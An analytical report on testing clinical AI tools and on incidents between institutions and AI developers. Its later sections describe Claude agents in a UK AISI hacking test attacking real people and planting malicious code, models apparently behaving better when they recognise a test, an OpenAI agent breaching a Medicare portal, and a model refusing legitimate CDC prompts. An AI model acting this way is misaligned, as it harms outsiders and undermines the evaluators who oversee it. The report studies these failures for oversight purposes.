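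The same study also shows how a poorly designed test can mislead. The researchers first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 98% in its March version to 2% in its June version. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "yes" to answering "no." When the researchers added an equal number of non-primes, the March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing a tool only on summaries in which a medicine had been stopped.

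Developers can miss the effects of their own updates too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. Results from the company's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

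A hospital can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of local cases and running them again after each update. Suppose it has 300 cases, and the new version corrects 12 of the old version's errors but makes three new ones. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time, so the new version is probably better. The three new errors still need attention, because doctors may have learned to look for the old ones. This only works if the hospital knows when the model has changed, which its contract may not guarantee.

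### A joint test in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on one of the largest published tests of a language model in live care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's work during a visit. When the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record to GPT-4o. A green mark means the model flagged no problems, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but need not follow.

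Penda had first audited 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. With a sample that small, the true rate of unsafe advice could still have been about 3%.

Penda randomly selected about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to have access to the new version from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The comparison covered 39,579 visits (the abstract gives a slightly higher number) to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Then 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from.

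The table gives the results for the main period, which began on March 1. The error rates are approximate.

| Kind of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
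| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These are useful improvements, though the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients. The tool also missed many errors. The doctors found an error in 34% of visits where its final mark for treatment was green. Its marks for the choice of tests were almost useless as a guide to quality, since the doctors found errors in 29% of red cases and 31% of green ones.

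Much of the benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a test of the model alone would not have shown most of this change.

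Penda's staff also found faults that OpenAI could hardly have found from its own offices:

- Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished writing, which trapped people in a cycle of warnings. Penda fixed this before launch.
- The tool slowed down badly once many clinicians were using it at the same time. Penda discovered this only by watching people work.
- Some of the advice called for tests that the clinics didn't have, or for medical history that they didn't routinely collect.
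- Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late.

Most of these are faults in how the tool fitted the clinics, not in the model. It is less clear whether local testing uncovered faults in GPT-4o itself. Clinicians complained that its advice on meningitis and heart attacks didn't match Kenyan guidelines, a mismatch OpenAI might have found by testing against those guidelines.

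The study has other limits. The doctors judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may reflect better paperwork. This seems most likely for history-taking, where the reduction was largest. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Patients did not clearly recover better. About 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference could have been due to chance, and only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

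Penda recorded seven patient-safety reports in the group with the tool and five in the group without it. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In one case, an infant died after the tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts weren't reliably visible at that point and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis, and Penda built the tool, so both had an interest in a good result. The random assignment and blind ratings make the findings more credible, but an independent team should repeat the study. PATH, a global health organization, has since started a randomized trial with Penda that measures patients' outcomes.

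The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. A hospital that relied only on GPT-4.1's ratings would have judged the tool considerably more effective than the doctors' ratings indicated.

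### How many hours a review takes

Few hospitals publish how much staff time their reviews take. One of the best figures comes from Stanford, where researchers tested two models, one supplied by Epic and one built at Stanford, that identify patients who might benefit from planning end-of-life care. The audit took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. Among general hospital patients whose doctors would not have been surprised if they died, Epic's model identified 20% and Stanford's identified 69%. This is another case in which a local test found a serious weakness in a supplied model, and 115 hours seems a modest amount of staff time for that result.

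The delay may be a bigger problem than the hours of work. If a developer releases three versions of a model in six months, it could replace the first two before a review of that length is finished.

Testing language models probably takes more hours because people have to read the output. In Groningen, two clinicians scored the summaries for each of 292 patients. If each clinician had also spent ten minutes with the patient's record, as the doctors at NYU did, that alone would have taken 97 hours. Checking 30,000 summaries, enough to rule out an error rate above one in 10,000, would take 5,000 hours, or about three clinicians working full-time for a year.

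The Nairobi study needed 7,053 ratings because two doctors rated some of the visits. At ten minutes each, the ratings would take nearly 1,200 hours. OpenAI could pay for that time, but a network of 16 low-cost clinics might not have been able to do so alone.

A tool can also keep using staff time after the review. The median visit in Nairobi lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, an extra 3.4 minutes each would total almost 23,000 hours. The extra time may be worthwhile if it prevents mistakes, but a review that measures only accuracy would not count it.

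### Local tests or national laboratories

In 2023, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that hospitals should test models on their own patients before using them and keep testing them afterward. This would replace the usual practice of testing a model at one or two outside institutions and assuming the results apply elsewhere. Later that year, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed in *JAMA* a national network of laboratories that would test health AI for everyone. Michael Pencina and Nigam Shah co-wrote both articles, so the two ideas are evidently compatible. The dispute is mostly about which should come first and who should pay.

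The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic are good evidence for repeating local tests. Across 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who triggered Epic's sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21%. The mix of patients had changed because hospitals had postponed routine operations and were admitting people with a new infection. Hospitals could not have predicted the increase from a laboratory certificate issued in 2019.

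The main argument for laboratories is that local testing repeats the same work. If 3,000 hospitals each spent 115 hours testing one tool, they would spend 345,000 hours in total. Many hospitals also lack the staff to do the testing, and Joyce and colleagues warn that this could widen the gap between rich and poor health systems.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model precisely, which money alone can't fix. Huang and colleagues found that 57% of critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, used predictive models in 2023 and 2024. Such a hospital might admit 1,000 patients a year. If 7% had sepsis, as at Michigan, it would have 70 cases from which to measure a model's sensitivity. If it measured 33%, the true figure would probably be between 22% and 44%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a very poor model, but too wide to compare two decent ones or check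 whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients. Michigan, with 2,552 cases, could place the figure between about 31% and 35%.

However, a laboratory could give thousands of hospitals the same wrong answer. If a national laboratory had tested Epic's first sepsis model against billing codes, it might well have approved the model, and Michigan might not have checked it. In 2024, some Republican members of Congress also objected that the Coalition for Health AI, which was promoting the laboratories, included large technology companies and hospital systems that could help judge their competitors' products.

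Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a tool with a serious fault, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. On average, 100 hospitals remain exposed whether one laboratory tests the tool for all of them or each hospital runs its own test. But with one laboratory, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are exposed and nobody knows. With separate tests, about 900 hospitals find the fault and can warn the others. If hospitals share what they find, even ten mediocre tests can be better than one good one. Ten hospitals that each miss half of all faults would all miss a given fault only about once in 1,000 times if their misses were unrelated. In practice their misses would overlap, so the real figure would be higher.

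This argument depends on hospitals warning one another, and many have no easy way to do so. It also assumes that every hospital runs a test, and many don't. For a hospital that would otherwise run no test, a laboratory's result is better than none.

A sensible division would have laboratories test for faults that are the same everywhere, such as measuring how often a given version of a model drops a medicine from a long record. They could gather enough cases to measure rare errors and rerun the tests for each new version. Hospitals would check how the tool works with their own notes, staff and patients. Laboratories would be less useful for models that each hospital trains on its own data, like Epic's second sepsis model, because there is no single model to certify.

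Shared software could reduce the work of local testing. In 2024, Epic released free tools that let hospitals calculate standard measures of a model's performance on their own data. With these tools, a small hospital doesn't have to write the code, but it should still choose for itself what counts as a correct answer, or it could repeat the problem with the billing codes. To test a drafting tool, the hospital could start by having clinicians compare 50 summaries with the patients' records, which would take about one working day at ten minutes each. If they found no serious omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, so the hospital would need the AI laboratory's figures for anything rarer.

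## Incidents and disputes between institutions and developers

### Medical transcription with Whisper

By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians at 40 health systems were using a tool from Nabla that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Nabla had built the tool on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, and estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", and the model sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had spoken.

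*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper added invented text to transcripts of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim about somebody. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer.

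The rate for a whole consultation could be much higher. If each consultation contained 50 passages, and each passage had an independent 1% chance of including invented text, about 40% of consultations would have at least one such passage. But the researchers tested Whisper alone, and Nabla had trained its version further on medical language, so the rate in Nabla's notes could have been quite different.

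OpenAI knew enough to publish a warning, and Nabla told reporters that it knew about the invented text and was working on the problem. It is less clear how many clinics knew. Nabla's tool erased the recordings, which protected patients' privacy but left doctors no good way to check a doubtful sentence in the draft against what the patient had said.

OpenAI could do little to stop this use because it had published Whisper's weights, which let companies run the model without an OpenAI account. People downloaded one version more than 4.2 million times in a single month. Nabla was in the best position to act because it could have kept a sample of recordings, with patients' consent, and counted the invented passages. A clinic could have asked for that count, or staged and recorded a few consultations to compare with the notes. Errors could go undetected if the clinics assumed that Nabla had done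 enough testing and Nabla relied on doctors to catch what remained.

The 1% figure is out of date. In late 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the recordings that had produced invented text, and most no longer did. OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2024) that it was continually working to reduce such inventions, and it has since released newer transcription models. But anyone can still run the old ones, and the doctors in UCLA's 2025 trial still reported occasional significant mistakes in Nabla's notes.

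### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of public hospitals, lets its staff use two general chat tools with patient information. One is VA GPT, which the department built, and the other is Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in notes, ask for a summary and copy the answer into the patient's record.

VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Veterans Health Administration had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Veterans Affairs, warned in January 2026 that this put patients at risk. Two offices led the health service's work on generative AI through an informal collaboration. They had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient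 Safety when they introduced the tools for clinical use.

The full report in June, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), explained how this had happened. The AI offices ran training sessions on clinical use and hosted a site where staff shared prompts, so they knew clinicians were using the tools. Of 135 prompts in one app on the site, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. But VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and did not class them as high-impact, so the federal requirements for testing and monitoring did not apply. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because chat tools write new text rather than finding existing pages.

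The VA had been much more careful with Ambient AI Scribe, a documentation tool it was piloting. It classed the tool as high-impact and applied the required safeguards. Because the VA classified each product by its official purpose rather than how staff used it, clinicians could produce similar notes with two tools that had received very different checks.

VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation to show what could go wrong. The study found invented content in 1.5% of sentences and rated 44% of the inventions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. That is about seven major inventions and six major omissions per 1,000 sentences, so a reviewer who looks only for invented facts could miss almost half of the serious errors.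 Nobody had measured the rates for the VA's own tools and prompts.

The patient-safety staff had almost no information about AI. The inspectors searched the VA's incident-reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The system had no category for it, and the VA could not tell which records AI had helped to write. The National Center for Patient Safety had asked for a category in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had not formally decided whether to add one.

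The VA's leaders could have prevented most of this by requiring tests before clinicians used the tools. One of them told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". For a chat tool, that level may be a single clinician writing a prompt, who can check their own notes but can't see that the same mistake is appearing in other hospitals. Microsoft was in a worse position to help, because it could hardly test prompts that VA staff were still writing.

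The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents. Colleagues reviewed the prompts first, and the team compared the results with the original material. The VA could check its most common clinical prompts in a similar way.

After the January memorandum, the VA added the patient-safety center to its AI assessment subcommittee and began work on an AI category for incident reports. It has promised guidance and quality checks for the chat tools by April 2027. VA OIG did not identify any patients harmed by the tools, but the VA's records would have made such patients very hard to find.

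### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the Pentagon) ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these events in detail.

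A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The evidence in the California case contradicted this. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. It also had no technical way to enforce its two limits. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before using. The Pentagon knew how it was using Claude, but it could learn how Anthropic's training had affected the model mainly by observing the model's behavior.

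Anthropic has more control over its commercial models. In 2025, one of them refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. The same kind of problem occurred when the anthrax patient's notes set off a biology safeguard. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the refusals, and the court found no sign that the company intended harm.

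Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
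| Anthropic's influence over Claude | None once the Pentagon has installed a model | Continues through the training of each new version |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for criticizing the government, which violated the right to free speech | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Result | Set aside one designation | Upheld the other by 2 to 1 |

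Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government relied instead on a lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's conduct. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

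The appeals court applied a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new one.

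Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, and its members have an interest in setting their own terms.

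The government's best argument is that an army that builds its operations around a model depends on the next version working too, and the supplier could train that version to refuse certain orders. Testing might not reveal this, since thousands of tests can easily miss a rare behavior. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

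Anthropic's best argument is that it had been open about the limits it set and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said that it based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Developers are often the first to know about such weaknesses, and the Pentagon would presumably want to hear about them. If a supplier risks exclusion for insisting on such a limit, other suppliers may be less willing to set one.

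The worry about future versions applies to every developer, including those that accept all lawful uses. It is a good reason to test each new version thoroughly and to have a second supplier ready. The government could plausibly reply that a company that has refused one demand is more likely to refuse another, but that seems a better reason to buy from somebody else than to treat the company as a security threat. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, so either could have avoided the lawsuits by ending the contract in the ordinary way.

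The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. In April the appeals court refused to suspend it while the case went ahead, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

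### Two investigations of one test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI gave the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters to see their full abilities. Some of the agents then acted against real people and organizations outside the test.

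Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which counted 19 such actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. The actions included trying to add malicious code to a real software project and creating false identities online. AISI knows of no resulting harm. The project's developer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The activity began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and the institute told the public a week later. AISI could have stopped the agents sooner with live monitoring or tighter limits on their internet access. Anthropic's usual safeguards might have blocked them, but the test required turning those off. The last check was therefore a software developer who had no part in the test.

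Both AISI and Anthropic published investigations in October. They had access to different evidence.

| Evidence | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the test | Everything on its own systems | The agents' transcripts |
| The test setup | Could rerun it with changes | Would have to rebuild it or get AISI's help |
| How the model was trained | Only what Anthropic shared | Yes |
| The model's internal workings | Only with Anthropic's help | Yes |

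In August, AISI was unsure whether the agents understood that their actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It replayed the scenario to investigate and published the results on October 23 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked the model about the attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

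This makes it less likely that the agents had mistaken real people for part of an exercise, though a model may not believe what a tester tells it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test.

Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Replays can show which circumstances make the behavior more or less common. Anthropic is better placed to find out which part of the training produced the behavior, and only Anthropic can change that training.

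Each organization was also investigating its own work, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. Anthropic arranged a more independent inquiry, by the evaluation group METR, into three other incidents in which its models had reached real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment. It gave METR eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. A hospital and a developer that disagreed about a serious error could appoint an investigator on similar terms and also provide access to the patient's record.

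AISI has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behavior, and is adding live monitoring and finer control over internet access. Because safeguards were deliberately turned off for this test, the 19 actions are very weak evidence of how Claude behaves in a hospital or bank.

### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

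The agent harmed Australia, which had not deployed it. No Australian review board had assessed the agent, and Australian officials could not turn it off. The portal's own security might have kept the agent out, but otherwise only OpenAI could have stopped it.

OpenAI may have known in June what its agent had done and failed to warn the government, or its monitoring may have missed the breach of a government system until September. Either way, Australia lost time it could have spent checking what the agent had reached and fixing the weakness before somebody else used it.

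A customer can ask for a contract that requires the developer to warn it promptly, but a third party whose system an agent breaks into has no such contract. The incident-reporting laws in California and the EU require developers to report to the authorities there, so even a prompt report might not have reached Australia. Requiring developers to tell the victim directly would be simpler. The Australian government is now planning stricter rules for AI.

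### A hospital group rejects a vendor

CommonSpirit Health, an American group of 150 hospitals, dropped the vendor of an ambient documentation tool while renegotiating their contract, because the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* reports that a 25-member committee covering technology, clinical care, ethics and finance made the decision.

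The committee could make this decision without testing the model, because CommonSpirit could ask the vendor during the negotiations how it wanted to use the data. Errors in the notes are harder to discover by asking the vendor. At Intermountain Health, another hospital group, a summarization tool was given a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room, and its summary said the care team had "cleaned the patient". Somebody had to compare the summary with the note to find that mistake.

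CommonSpirit also had unusual bargaining power, because a vendor has a strong reason to satisfy a customer with 150 hospitals. A small rural hospital might have had to accept the same terms or go without the tool. CommonSpirit's decision protected only its own patients. AHA's account doesn't name the vendor, so the vendor's other customers can't learn from it that they should check their contracts.

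The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and CommonSpirit has 260 active tools. If each tool had needed one approval, the committee would have rejected about 6% of proposals. The real rate could differ because some tools may be older than the committee and one proposal may cover several tools. A low rate wouldn't prove that the committee is lenient, since staff may not propose uses they expect it to reject.

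CommonSpirit's chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, also warns against treating AI as uniquely dangerous. The group's AI dashboard includes the number 120, the number of deaths last year in parking areas at hospitals across North America. The figure is a fair reminder that hospitals accept other risks, but nobody has a comparable count of mistakes in AI-written notes.

### How often such things happen

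These six cases became public for particular reasons; for example, journalists investigated Whisper, an inspector general chose to examine the VA, and Anthropic could afford to sue the government. A hospital that quietly corrects a bad summary, or settles a disagreement with its vendor by phone, rarely makes the news. Dramatic incidents attract attention even when they are rare, so public cases can make some problems look more common than they are and leave others out entirely.

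A count of the VA's incident reports can be misleading. Suppose that one AI-written note in 1,000 contains a serious error, and that staff notice one in ten of these errors, report one in ten of those they notice, and mention AI in one in ten of the reports. A million notes would then contain 1,000 serious errors but produce, on average, only one report that mentions AI, with a 37% chance of no such report.

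To estimate the real rate of serious errors, a hospital would have to label the notes that AI helped to write, so that it could draw a random sample of them, and ask clinicians to compare the sample with the patients' records. If it checked 1,000 notes and found five serious errors, the rate would probably be between about 0.2% and 1.2%.
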